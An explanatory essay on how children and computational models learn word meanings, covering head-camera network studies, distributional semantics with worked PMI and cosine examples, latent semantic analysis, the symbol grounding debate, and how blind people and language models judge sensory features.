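Researchers can separate the two by training a neural network on a child's experience and leaving out one part at a time. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the head-camera recordings described earlier, which cover about 1% of one child's waking hours in that period. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

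Their network has two parts. One turns a video frame into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items get similar lists, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the embeddings of a frame and an utterance more alike if they occurred together and less alike if they didn't. This co-occurrence is the network's only signal about what words mean, and it is unreliable because parents often talk about things outside the frame. The visual part had already learned from the same child's video without any speech.

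Vong and colleagues tested the network by giving it a word and four images and checking which image it placed closest to the word. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. One test used frames from the child's own recordings and covered 22 categories, such as "crib" and "stairs". The other used photographs of single objects on a white background and covered 64 categories.

| Version of the network | Child's own video | Photographs of objects |
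|---|---|---|
| Full version | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Utterances paired with the wrong frames | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Visual part left untrained | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million images and captions from the web | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Same visual part, trained on thousands of labelled frames | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The version with an untrained visual part offers evidence in the dispute over whether the narrowing comes mostly from architecture or from observation. It was trained on the same speech as the full version but had learned nothing from the video, and it scored 23.6 points lower on the child's own frames. Learning from the video therefore made a large difference beyond what the architecture and speech provided. But another version, trained from scratch without separate visual training, still reached 58.3%, so the network could do most of its visual learning while matching frames with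 speech.

The full version did much worse on the photographs. It scored above 50% for only 16 of the 64 categories, including some whose names had come up a few times in training. On the child's video it did badly with "hand", because the parents mostly said the word while the child was playing with sand, and the network linked it to sand. It also did badly with words such as "toy", which cover things that look little alike. It needed more examples than toddlers sometimes do. Vong and colleagues estimate that it could learn many of the words from ten to a hundred natural pairings, and that one direct label was worth at least seven of these.

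Vong's 2024 study used recordings from a single child, so the result could have reflected something unusual about that household. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) trained separate networks on recordings from three children, about 500 hours in all. On a test with 41 categories, the networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest-scoring network was trained on recordings from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things unrelated to what the child was looking at. Training on about 3.5 times as much material from the original child as in the 2024 study raised the score on the 22 categories only a little, to 63.2%.

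Other researchers have changed how the network learns. *Objects Before Words* (2026) gives it a bias towards objects. The system picks out regions of the image that might be objects, follows them from frame to frame, and matches words with these regions rather than with whole frames. On a test with 15 categories from the same child's recordings, it scored 2.6 points higher than Vong's network, so a built-in bias towards lasting objects helps such a network slightly. Vong's network also goes through its data repeatedly and in random order, which no child can do. Bowers (2025) argues that differences like this undermine any conclusions about children. In response, *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) trains a network on the recordings once, in chronological order, and reports that it still learns to link words with objects.

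Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, had far more material, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The visual part of their network was trained beforehand and then left unchanged, so the network had to learn only the link between words and images from the children's recordings. They compared a visual part trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled pictures from the internet with one that had the same architecture but was trained only on video from the children's cameras. With the internet-trained visual part, the network matched words to photographs of 60 common objects 81.6% of the time. With the one trained on child video, it scored far lower, though still better than chance.

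Both visual parts could sort the test photographs into the right categories almost perfectly, but their results differed when the network had to learn words from cluttered scenes at home. So a learner can have a category, in the sense of telling apples from shoes in clear photographs, and still be unable to make good use of the word "apple" when it hears it in the kitchen.

This result fits Wentworth's view that most of the learning has to happen before the labels arrive, because one network learned much more than the other from the same speech. But it also raises a difficulty for him, because unlabelled video of what children see did not produce good enough vision for learning words, at least with current methods. Good enough vision came from a far larger set of pictures that people had taken and selected. Children's better vision may come from evolution, from the many hours that no camera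 recorded, or from handling things as well as looking at them. Frank and colleagues leave open how much of it is inherited, and whether children acquire it before or while they learn words.

They also used an AI model to rate each pair, and by its ratings only about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. A network trained on just these utterances scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on all of them. The 10% figure agrees well with the earlier finding by Medina and colleagues that only a small minority of naming events are informative, although that study used adult viewers and a different measure.

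The networks and the children also improved at different times. The networks began to learn words from small amounts of data and improved gradually. Twelve-month-olds know few of the words in the test, according to their parents, although they have already had more hours of experience than any of the networks. Their vocabulary then grows rapidly in the second year. If one-year-olds already had candidate meanings and needed only the labels, it would be surprising that they had learned so few words after a year of hearing people talk. Frank and colleagues suggest that memory, attention, concepts and social understanding may all still be developing, and parents may not notice some words that infants partly understand.

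### How names help to form categories

Labels can help children form new categories as well as name ones they already have. In 1995, Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow reported that infants about a year old were more likely to treat different toys, such as various animals, as one kind of thing if the experimenter called each toy by the same made-up noun. They described words as invitations to form categories.

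LaTourrette and Waxman (2018), in *A little labeling goes a long way*, tested how many objects need to be named for children to form a category. They showed 96 two-year-olds a series of objects from an unfamiliar category, then used the children's interest in something new to test whether they had formed the category. The children succeeded when they heard a name for every object, and did just as well when they heard it only for the first two. They failed when they heard no names or when only objects at the end of the series were named.

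The last condition fits the language-learning argument least well. If children first group what they see and then attach a name to the group, a name that comes last should work at least as well as one that comes first. In this experiment it didn't work at all. A name at the start seems to have changed what the children learned from the unlabelled objects that followed. *Distributional Learning of Appearance* describes one way this could happen. The learner forms a rough idea of the category from a few labelled examples, uses it to recognise unlabelled ones, and then refines the idea using those. Machine learning researchers call learning from both labelled and unlabelled examples semi-supervised learning.

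Wentworth could answer that the experiment lasted only a few minutes, while a child has months to get used to apples and dogs. That seems right, and the infants who told cats from dogs at three months show that some categories need no name. A child's failure to look longer at something new is also weak evidence that the child has no category. But the experiment used two-year-olds, who are good at learning words, and they showed a category only with two names. It would be risky to assume that toddlers had every category they can name before they learned its name, particularly a category whose members don't look much alike.

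Learning names may also change how children learn later words. Toddlers tend to extend a new name for an object to other things of the same shape, rather than to things of the same colour or material. Psychologists call this the shape bias, and there is evidence that children acquire it by learning words. Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for several categories whose members shared a shape. The children then began to extend new names by shape, and they learned more object names at home than children who hadn't had the training. They had apparently learned from the early names which features object names tend to depend on.

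In *Lexical Leveraging in Novel Word Learning*, Yuile, Kueser and colleagues taught new words to 135 children aged 24 months by naming the objects directly. The children learned a word more easily when it belonged to a category they already knew more about, so a child who knows many fruits has an advantage in learning "lychee". This held even after the researchers accounted for how many perceptible features the new item had. Those features gave extra help only to children with small vocabularies. Research of this kind usually judges what children know about a category by the words they know for its members. A child who knows many words for fruit may have seen more fruit, but may also have learned from those words what sort of thing people call a fruit.

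A child who learns "lychee" from one example may therefore be relying on many earlier labels, as well as on everything learned by looking. The example supplies the sound of the word and evidence that people have a name for this kind of thing, neither of which the child could discover by looking at the fruit. But a single view contains almost no information about how lychees vary, so it can't by itself enable the child to recognise the next one in a different bowl, from a different angle and in a different light.

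## Learning word meanings from language alone

Adults know far more words than anyone ever taught them by pointing at things. A parent can hold up a lychee and name it, but no one can do this for "of", "inflation" or "espionage". *How Many Words Do We Know?* (Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues, 2016) estimates that the average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows about 42,000 words, not counting names or inflected forms such as "walked".

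Learning 42,000 words is a somewhat smaller task than it sounds, because they belong to only about 11,100 families of related words, such as "nominate", "nomination" and "nominee", and a person who knows one member can often work out the others. Brysbaert and colleagues also count words that a person knows little about beyond the fact that they exist.

Teaching can explain only a little of children's vocabulary growth. Robbins and Ehri (1994) cite a finding that vocabulary lessons took up between 0.4% and 1% of class time in grades 3 to 6. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, cite a guess by experts that such lessons add at most 100 words a year, or 1,200 over 12 years of school. Conversation can't supply the rest, because most words hardly ever come up in it. Landauer and Dumais estimate that speech contains less than a quarter as many different words as people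 can read by the end of high school. They conclude that older children must learn most of their new words by reading.

### Learning words while reading

Nagy, Herman and Anderson (1985), in *Learning words from context*, had 57 eighth-graders read a text of about 1,000 words, either a spy story or a textbook passage about rivers. The students didn't know the study was about vocabulary. After a short memory task, each student explained 15 hard words from each text, such as "gendarme" and "levee", to an interviewer, and then took a multiple-choice test on the same words. The researchers used the results of students who had read the other text to estimate how many of a text's words its readers had already known.

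Students who read a text had about an 11% chance of learning an unknown word well enough to explain it fully, and about a 15% chance of learning it well enough to pick its meaning from a list of similar ones. Most of the words appeared only once.

These students were fairly good readers, and the interviews began within about half an hour. But Nagy, Anderson and Herman (1987), in *Learning Word Meanings From Context During Normal Reading*, waited six days before testing 352 children in grades 3, 5 and 7, and still found small gains in every grade. De Glopper, Fukkink and Swanborn, in *Incidenteel woorden leren tijdens het lezen*, combined 20 studies of normal reading and also found about 15%. Silverman's doctoral thesis is less encouraging. After sixth-graders had met a word once in a story, sensitive tests showed only that they could tell it apart from other words.

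Even a small chance of learning each unfamiliar word while reading can add up to many words. Nagy and colleagues estimate that a child in the middle grades reads about a million words a year, of which 15 to 55 per 1,000 are unfamiliar. They calculate that this reading adds 750 to 5,500 words a year to the child's vocabulary, with a midpoint of 3,125. They estimate that a child's vocabulary grows by about 3,300 words a year in total. Reading would account for nearly all of that growth at the midpoint but less than a quarter at the low end.

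Some words in the study, such as "espionage", were new names for something the students probably already knew about. Others, such as "drainage basin", probably named something new to them. For a word of the first kind, a reader only has to work out which familiar idea it names, but for the second kind they also have to learn the idea from the text.

### How text carries information about meaning

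A program can learn word meanings from text alone because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. The linguist Zellig Harris argued in 1954 that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their contexts differ. J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." This idea is called the distributional hypothesis.

Suppose a program counts how often each of five nouns occurs close to four other words. The counts here are invented.

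| | the | juicy | ripe | furry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| pear | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| mango | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| dog | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| cat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row is a simple embedding of a noun. To compare two rows, the program treats them as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. For "apple" and "dog" this gives 100 / (√200 × √200), or 0.5, and the cosine for "apple" and "mango" is also 0.5. Raw counts make "apple" as similar to "dog" as to "mango" because all three words occur with "the".

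The remedy is to give less weight to company that any word might keep. A common measure for this is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(word, context) = log₂ [ P(word, context) / (P(word) × P(context)) ]

P(word, context) is the share of all counts in one cell of the table, P(word) is the share in that cell's row, and P(context) is the share in its column. If a word and a context were unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the PMI would be 0. "Apple" accounts for 20 of the table's 120 counts, "juicy" for 20, and the two together for 10. They therefore occur together three times as often as chance would predict, and their PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58. "The" has a PMI of 0 with every noun, so it contributes nothing. An empty cell would give minus infinity, which programs usually replace with 0.

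| | juicy | ripe | furry | juicy and ripe combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 1.12 |
| pear | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.83 |
| mango | 0 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.12 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

"Apple" now has nothing in common with "dog", but it has nothing in common with "mango" either, since nobody in this small sample wrote "ripe apple" or "juicy mango". The next step, compression, fixes this. The program looks for a smaller set of columns from which it can rebuild the table with as little error as possible. If it keeps only two, one is "furry" and the other is a blend of "juicy" and "ripe", because "pear" occurs with both. The last column of the table shows this blend, which is the sum of the two values divided by √2. With only these two columns, the cosine between "apple" and "dog" is 0, while the cosine between "apple" and "mango" is 1, even though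 they never shared an informative neighbour.

It has also lost the difference between an apple and a mango. If it kept only one column, that column would be "furry", and the program would have no information about fruit.

A large language model gets a similar result by predicting the next word, because "apple" and "mango" help predict much the same text and so get similar embeddings. It also uses word order and long stretches of earlier text, so it can represent "bat" differently in a story about cricket than in one about caves.

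### A program that read an encyclopedia

Landauer and Dumais tried this kind of learning on real text, using a method called latent semantic analysis. They took 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students and divided them into 30,473 samples, averaging about 150 words each. Their program counted how often each of 60,768 words appeared in each sample. It then adjusted the counts with a formula that, like PMI, gives less weight to words found everywhere, and compressed the 30,473 numbers for each word to 300.

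They tested the program on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Each question gives a word and asks which of four others is closest to it in meaning, and the program chose the one with the highest cosine. It scored 64.4%, including a quarter of a point for each of six questions with words missing from the encyclopedia. Applicants to American colleges from countries where English isn't the main language had averaged 64.5%. The wrong answers that the program rated closest also tended to be the ones more applicants chose.

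The score depended heavily on the amount of compression. After a correction for guessing, it was 52.5% with 300 columns, but 16% without compression and 13% with two or three columns. The encyclopedia evidently contained far more information about the words than simple comparisons of their contexts could extract.

A synonym test measures one part of knowing a word. The program could match two words for the same colour without any visual input, and *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, Foltz and Laham, 1998) describes what the method extracts as "contextual-usage meaning". Still, the program learned which words were similar without labelled examples, and from fewer words than many people hear in a year.

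### Can reading teach words that aren't on the page?

Landauer and Dumais also used the program to address a puzzle about how children learn words. By their figures, a typical seventh-grader learns 10 to 15 words a day and reads about 50 paragraphs. In reading experiments, children learned roughly one word for every 20 paragraphs, or only 2.5 words a day at that rate. Landauer and Dumais proposed that most of the other words a child learns in a day are ones the child didn't read that day. In the small example above, the program could link "apple" with "mango" only because of the counts for "pear", so text containing one word can affect how the program represents others.

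To measure the effect in the program, they replaced some of the test words with nonsense words, then varied both the number of samples containing each nonsense word and the number of other samples. The program did better on a nonsense word when it received more samples of either kind. They fitted a formula to these results and applied it to an imaginary seventh-grader who had read 3.8 million words. According to the formula, reading another paragraph would increase the child's vocabulary by 0.05 words among those in the paragraph and 0.15 among those not in it. At 50 paragraphs a day, the child would learn 10 new words a day, three-quarters of them from paragraphs that didn't contain them.

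The 0.15 is the sum of tiny gains across the whole language. For a word that occurs exactly twice in a five-million-word collection of school texts, reading a paragraph that doesn't contain it raises the chance of a correct answer by about seven in a million. There are more than 11,000 such words, and together they provide over half of the 0.15. A slight error in the formula would therefore change the result considerably, and Landauer and Dumais also had to apply it to words both rarer and more common than those they had tested. They assumed that a learner gains as much from an encyclopedia sample as from a shorter schoolbook paragraph, which is probably harmless, since halving the length of the samples hardly changed the program's performance. The largest assumption is that children learn from text roughly as the program does.

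In 1995, Carver and Leibert denied that ordinary reading teaches children new words, after testing children in grades 4 to 6 before and after a summer reading programme. Landauer and Dumais replied that the children had read about 225,000 words, which should have taught them around 600 new ones, or 0.1% to 0.2% of all the words they might know. A 100-question test taken by 50 children couldn't detect a gain that small. The reply is fair, but it also means that an ordinary vocabulary test couldn't confirm the indirect gains.

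Landauer and Dumais may also have overestimated how much there is to explain. They assume that a child meets about one unknown word per paragraph, or 14 per 1,000 words, and their figures imply a 5% chance of learning it. Nagy and colleagues allow for up to 55 unknown words per 1,000 and roughly a 10% chance of learning each, and they estimate slower yearly vocabulary growth. With their middle estimates, learning from the words a child actually reads accounts for nearly all of that growth. The indirect effect occurs in Landauer and Dumais's program, but it remains a conjecture about children.

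### What younger children can learn from other words

Toddlers can't read, and the speech they hear offers fewer clues of this kind. In *A distributional perspective on the gavagai problem in early word learning*, Aslin and Wang (2021) examined transcripts of parents talking to six children aged 20 months or younger. The word before "ball" was usually "the", "a" or "your". The most common descriptive word before it, "red", appeared there only 5.5% of the time. A learner could infer from "the" and "a" that "ball" is a noun, but not that balls are round. Aslin and Wang add that children don't seem to use grammar to narrow down what a new word refers to until well into their second year.

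Grammar particularly helps children learn verbs. Whenever a dog chases a cat, the cat is fleeing from the dog, so a child who hears a new verb while watching can't easily tell which of the two it means. In 1990 the psychologist Lila Gleitman argued that children also use the kinds of sentence a verb appears in, an idea known as syntactic bootstrapping. A verb that takes three nouns, as in "she gives him the ball", often describes a transfer. One that takes a whole sentence, as in "she thinks he left", usually describes thinking, perceiving or speaking.

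In the same year, Letitia Naigles tested it on two-year-olds. They watched a duck push a rabbit into a crouch while both animals waved their arms. Some children heard that the duck was "gorping the bunny", and others that the duck and the bunny were "gorping". Two screens then showed the pushing and the waving separately. The first group looked longer at the pushing and the second at the waving. In 1999 Jane Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues reported that adults guessed verbs poorly from muted scenes. They did much better with the sentence frames, even when nonsense words replaced the nouns.

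But a frame only narrows the possible meanings. "Gorping the bunny" could still mean pushing, lifting or tickling it, and the children needed the video to tell which. They also had to know the words "duck" and "bunny" already.

Co-occurrence seems to shape how children organise the nouns they know. In 2020 Layla Unger, Olivera Savic and Vladimir Sloutsky compared pairs such as "sock" and "foot", which people often say together, with pairs such as "sock" and "pants", which belong to the same category. Four- and five-year-olds already linked words that people say together, whereas links within a category became stronger with age. Children also see socks on feet, so language may not have created the links.

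The same researchers later avoided that difficulty by teaching made-up words to children aged 4 to 8 and to adults. The ability to link two words heard together developed earlier than the ability to link two words that had merely occurred with the same third word. A child who infers from "juicy mango" that a mango is a fruit needs the later ability, because the only connection between "mango" and "apple" is that both occur with "juicy". Preschoolers may therefore learn less than a program does from which words occur together.

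### Language models with a child's share of text

The speech that young children hear contains information about categories. In 2018 Philip Huebner and Jon Willits trained neural networks to predict the next word in about five million words of speech addressed to children up to the age of three. The networks had no pictures or labels, but they came to represent words from the same category in similar ways, with smaller groups inside larger ones. Aslin and Wang had looked only at the immediate neighbours of a few common words, whereas these networks could combine weak clues from the whole collection. The collection came from many families, so it differs from the speech a single child would hear.

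Teams in the BabyLM Challenge have been training language models on limited amounts of text since 2023. The 2026 rules allow up to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Large language models typically train on trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026).

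For comparison, Brysbaert and colleagues use a figure of 16,000 words heard in conversation each day, based on recordings of students. At that rate, a person hears 10 million words in less than two years and 100 million in about 17. Hearing a trillion would take about 170,000 years.

The organisers of the first BabyLM Challenge reported that the winning models outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a model can do well on the challenge's tests with roughly the amount of language a person hears while growing up. But the main tests measure grammar, such as whether a model assigns a higher probability to "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps". *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses one of the challenge's tests of world knowledge only as a supplement, partly because its results seem noisier. It also notes that models in the challenge may go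 through their text ten times. And according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first round resembled what children hear or read, while the rest included Wikipedia.

Latent semantic analysis allows a more direct comparison of how fast people and programs learn meanings. Landauer and Dumais's formula implies that a third encounter with a word raised the program's chance of a correct answer from about 46% to 49%, which is 5% or 6% of the distance to certainty. The eighth-graders gained about 15% by the same measure on a difficult multiple-choice test. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but the students apparently learned more from each encounter. They had 13 years of experience of the world and could follow the sentences, whereas the program ignored word order.

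### For which words, and at what age

Children probably do not learn the meanings of most of their first words from language. These words are mainly names for people and things around the child, and the words next to them in speech are mostly "the" and "a", which give few clues to their meaning. "Of" and "the", which most children use by their third year, are exceptions because nobody can point to what they mean.

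Between the ages of two and five, how much children rely on language to learn a word's meaning depends on the kind of word. A child can learn "spoon" from seeing and using spoons, but could hardly learn "think" without hearing it in sentences. For verbs that name visible actions, children can use both the sentence and the scene, since each rules out meanings that the other leaves open. There is no good estimate of how the whole vocabulary divides among these kinds at this age, so any claim about how children learn most words would be a guess.

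The claim that people learn most word meanings from language alone is defensible from the middle years of school onwards. If a child starts school knowing 10,000 words and will know 42,000 at 20, the child has yet to learn about three-quarters of them, and the studies of reading suggest that text could provide most of those. Adults continue to learn this way. Hulme et al. (2019) note that people generally infer new meanings in their first language from context, without trying to memorise them. "Most" is therefore reasonable for an adult's vocabulary if each word counts once, but much less so if words are weighted by how often people say them, because the most common words are largely ones people learned as small children.

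Later words also depend on earlier ones. Students can learn from a spy story that a gendarme is a policeman only if they already know what a policeman is. Landauer and Dumais suggest that language can also help a child learn labels. If a child has heard enough about rabbits to associate them with dogs, fur and ears, it is less surprising that the child can connect the word to the animal after seeing a rabbit and hearing its name a few times. So when an older child learns a word from one example, the candidate meaning may have come from years of listening and reading. Wentworth's toddlers are therefore better evidence for learning by watching than older children are.

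## What text leaves out of meaning

Latent semantic analysis chose synonyms about as well as foreign applicants to American colleges, although its only input was text from an encyclopedia. But an applicant who knows that "scarlet" is close to "red" can also find the red coat on a rack. The program couldn't do that, so it is unclear whether it had learned what "red" means.

What text leaves out depends partly on which ability counts as understanding a word. Reference is the relation between a word and the things it applies to, and someone who has mastered it for "red" can pick out the red things in a room. Inferential knowledge lets a person draw conclusions from sentences that contain the word. It includes knowing that red is closer to orange than to green, and that a coat that is red all over isn't blue. Grounding is the link between a word and perception or action, and nobody could pick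 out the red things without some such link.

### The argument that form is not enough

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a program that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The person looks up one unfamiliar word and finds several more, looks those up, and eventually comes back to the first without having learned what any of them means. If definitions connect words only to other words, at least some words must get their meaning in another way. Harnad proposes that basic words connect to the senses through detectors, some inborn and some learned, that pick out the members of a category. Definitions can then combine these words to give the meanings of others. A person who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

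*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a person must learn without relying on definitions before definitions can supply the rest. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues estimated that about 1% of the words in a dictionary would be enough, if each definition may use words already defined. The estimate suggests that a small grounded vocabulary could let a person learn many other words from definitions. Real learners probably need more than 1%, because a definition rarely gives the whole meaning of a word.

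*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that large language models work differently. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller make a related argument about models that learn from text.

1. Text consists of form, such as marks on a page.

2. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate.

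3. A model trained only on text receives the forms but nothing from the other side of this relation.

4. So the model cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts text.

"Climbing towards NLU" argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. It illustrates this with an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus had to find a coconut among other objects, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. The argument does not cover models that also learn from pictures, as many current chatbots do.

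### How much relations among words can supply

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the second premise, at least where it makes reference essential to meaning. People understand "justice" without being able to point at it, and "aphid-sized accordion" though none exist. They also understand "postage stamp", though no typical feature of stamps seems necessary. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or track them entirely online. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to others, as the concept of a stamp relates to payment, letter and delivery.

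Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the third premise. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model may be able to infer the relations among those concepts from the writing, as an astronomer can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like and so lacks part of the concept, but they deny that this leaves it with no meaning at all.

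Another reply is that reference matters but a speaker can inherit it. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in much the same way from the people whose texts they learn from. If they are right, the octopus's word would refer to coconuts in the sense that interests philosophers of language, but the octopus still couldn't find the coconut, because it would lack the ability that a toddler shows with apples.

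*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even a theory that bases meaning on inference needs some contact with the world. For example, people say "this is a cat" because they see one, and they act differently after hearing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

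Part of the disagreement may be about a small amount of missing information. Suppose twelve hues are evenly spaced around a circle. A learner that has never seen a colour knows from text how similar every pair of hue words is. It then gains sight, judges how similar the hues look, and tries to match the words to the hues. Twenty-four matches preserve all the similarities, because the circle of words can be rotated into twelve positions and also flipped over. If somebody points to red and names it, only two matches remain, and naming orange as well settles all twelve words.

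The example assumes that the two circles match exactly, which real learners can't count on. Piantadosi and Hill cite early evidence that an approximate match is possible. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues reported that a model trained on text recovered important parts of the arrangement of colours. Patel and Pavlick found that language models could match their colour words to actual colours after a few examples. So a model can learn how colours are arranged without seeing any, and a few labelled examples can then connect that arrangement to the world. Text leaves out this connection, and without it the model can't pick out anything in the world.

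### Lake and Murphy's list

Psychologists want a theory of word meaning to explain everything people do with words, including asking for things and acting on what others say. Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, argue that a word is a pointer to a concept, and that the concept connects it to perception, action and general knowledge. They list five things that a representation of word meaning should make possible and that text-based models of the time did not adequately support:

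- describing a scene in view, or understanding such a description, as in "That knife is in the wrong place";
- choosing words because of one's own desires, goals or plans, such as wanting a knife to cut the butter;
- responding appropriately to requests, such as "Pick up the knife carefully";
- producing and understanding new combinations, such as "apartment dog";
- changing one's beliefs about the world after being told something, for example that dolphins are mammals.

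They required only that a system with cameras or hands be able to use a model's representations, not that the model have cameras or hands itself. The embedding of "knife" failed this test because it was related only to the embeddings of words such as "blade" and "sharp", which were in turn related only to those of other words. Nothing in it could help a robot recognise a knife.

Adding pictures helped less than one might expect. Lake and Murphy tested an image-captioning program that was good at naming suitcases in ordinary photographs but described a blue car with its bonnet open as having a suitcase on top. They also gave an object-recognition program photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers. In the median case, the program ranked "umbrella" 181st out of 1,000 labels. It had learned what umbrellas usually look like but not their purpose, which can be learned from text.

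These programs are now far out of date. Current chatbots carry out requests and interpret new phrases, and those trained on images can describe photographs. Their behaviour meets much of what the list requires, though often with the help of training on more than text. It is harder to tell whether they choose words because of their own desires. A chatbot that searches for a flight is pursuing a goal that a user gave it, and it is far from clear that it wants anything itself.

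### What people born blind know about appearance

People who have never seen provide a natural test of how much language can convey about sight. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who used "look" and "see" by the age of three. When they told blindfolded sighted children to look up, the children tilted their heads, but Kelli kept hers still and reached up with her hands. When they told her she could touch a table but not look at it, she only tapped it, and when they said she could look at it, she explored it thoroughly with her hands. She also understood that sighted people can see things they aren't touching.

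Kelli had therefore learned that looking is a deliberate way of finding out about something, and had connected "look" to touch, the sense she used for this. Landau and Gleitman checked whether her mother said "look" and "see" mainly when an object was within reach. An object being within reach did not distinguish the two words well enough from other verbs, but the kinds of sentence they appeared in did. So Kelli seems to have learned part of the meaning from the language around her, and she grounded it in what she felt with her hands.

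Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) tested knowledge of appearance in more detail. They asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, but not perfectly, on everything except colour. For example, both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*.

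The blind participants seem to have inferred much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they tended to treat bats as having the texture of mice and the shape of birds. This reasoning works well for fur and feathers but rarely reveals whether an animal is brown or black. If the blind participants had instead relied on remembering what sighted people told them, such as that elephants are grey, they should have known most about the features that are easiest to put into words. Colour was the easiest when Kim and colleagues had sighted people describe the animals, yet it was where the blind and sighted groups disagreed most.

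Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied that embeddings learned from text also reflect some of these similarities in appearance, so the blind participants could have picked them up from how people use the animals' names. Kim and colleagues answered that a learner must still infer shape from word use. Both sides agree that a listener can learn something about a bat's shape from language without anyone describing it, but they disagree about how.

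People can also know a fact about appearance without relying on it. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most of the blind participants were good at naming the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour is part of what makes a lemon resemble a banana to sighted people, but it seems to have had little effect on which foods seemed similar to the blind participants.

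*Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differed more for birds and mammals than for places. The blind participants may still have understood birds just as well. Sighted city dwellers rely heavily on appearance when they compare birds, whereas experts rely more on behaviour and ecology. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people listed fewer perceptible features of animals than sighted people did. They also gestured less often about animals, but not about objects that people handle.

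This evidence does not show that language alone is enough, because people born blind can still touch, hear and move around, and they learned most of their early words from others while doing so. A model trained only on text lacks these sources of grounding as well as sight.

### How language models rate sight, touch and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared these models with people on about 4,442 words, using two existing sets of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on seven features, including how pleasant or exciting they are and how easy to picture. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word names through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with each of five body parts.

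Xu and colleagues gave four language models nearly the same instructions as the people. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. At first the models kept replying that they had no bodies, so Xu and colleagues asked how much human beings experience a flower by smelling it, rather than how much the model did.

The table gives correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means a model put the words in the same order as people did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The figures for the last three features come from *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study.

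| Feature | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with individual people as much as people agreed with each other. On all seven general features, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body, GPT-4 was not measurably worse than a person. The other three models did as well as a person in nine of 21 comparisons on the general features, but in none on the senses or the body. Taking account of how concrete the words were hardly changed the pattern.

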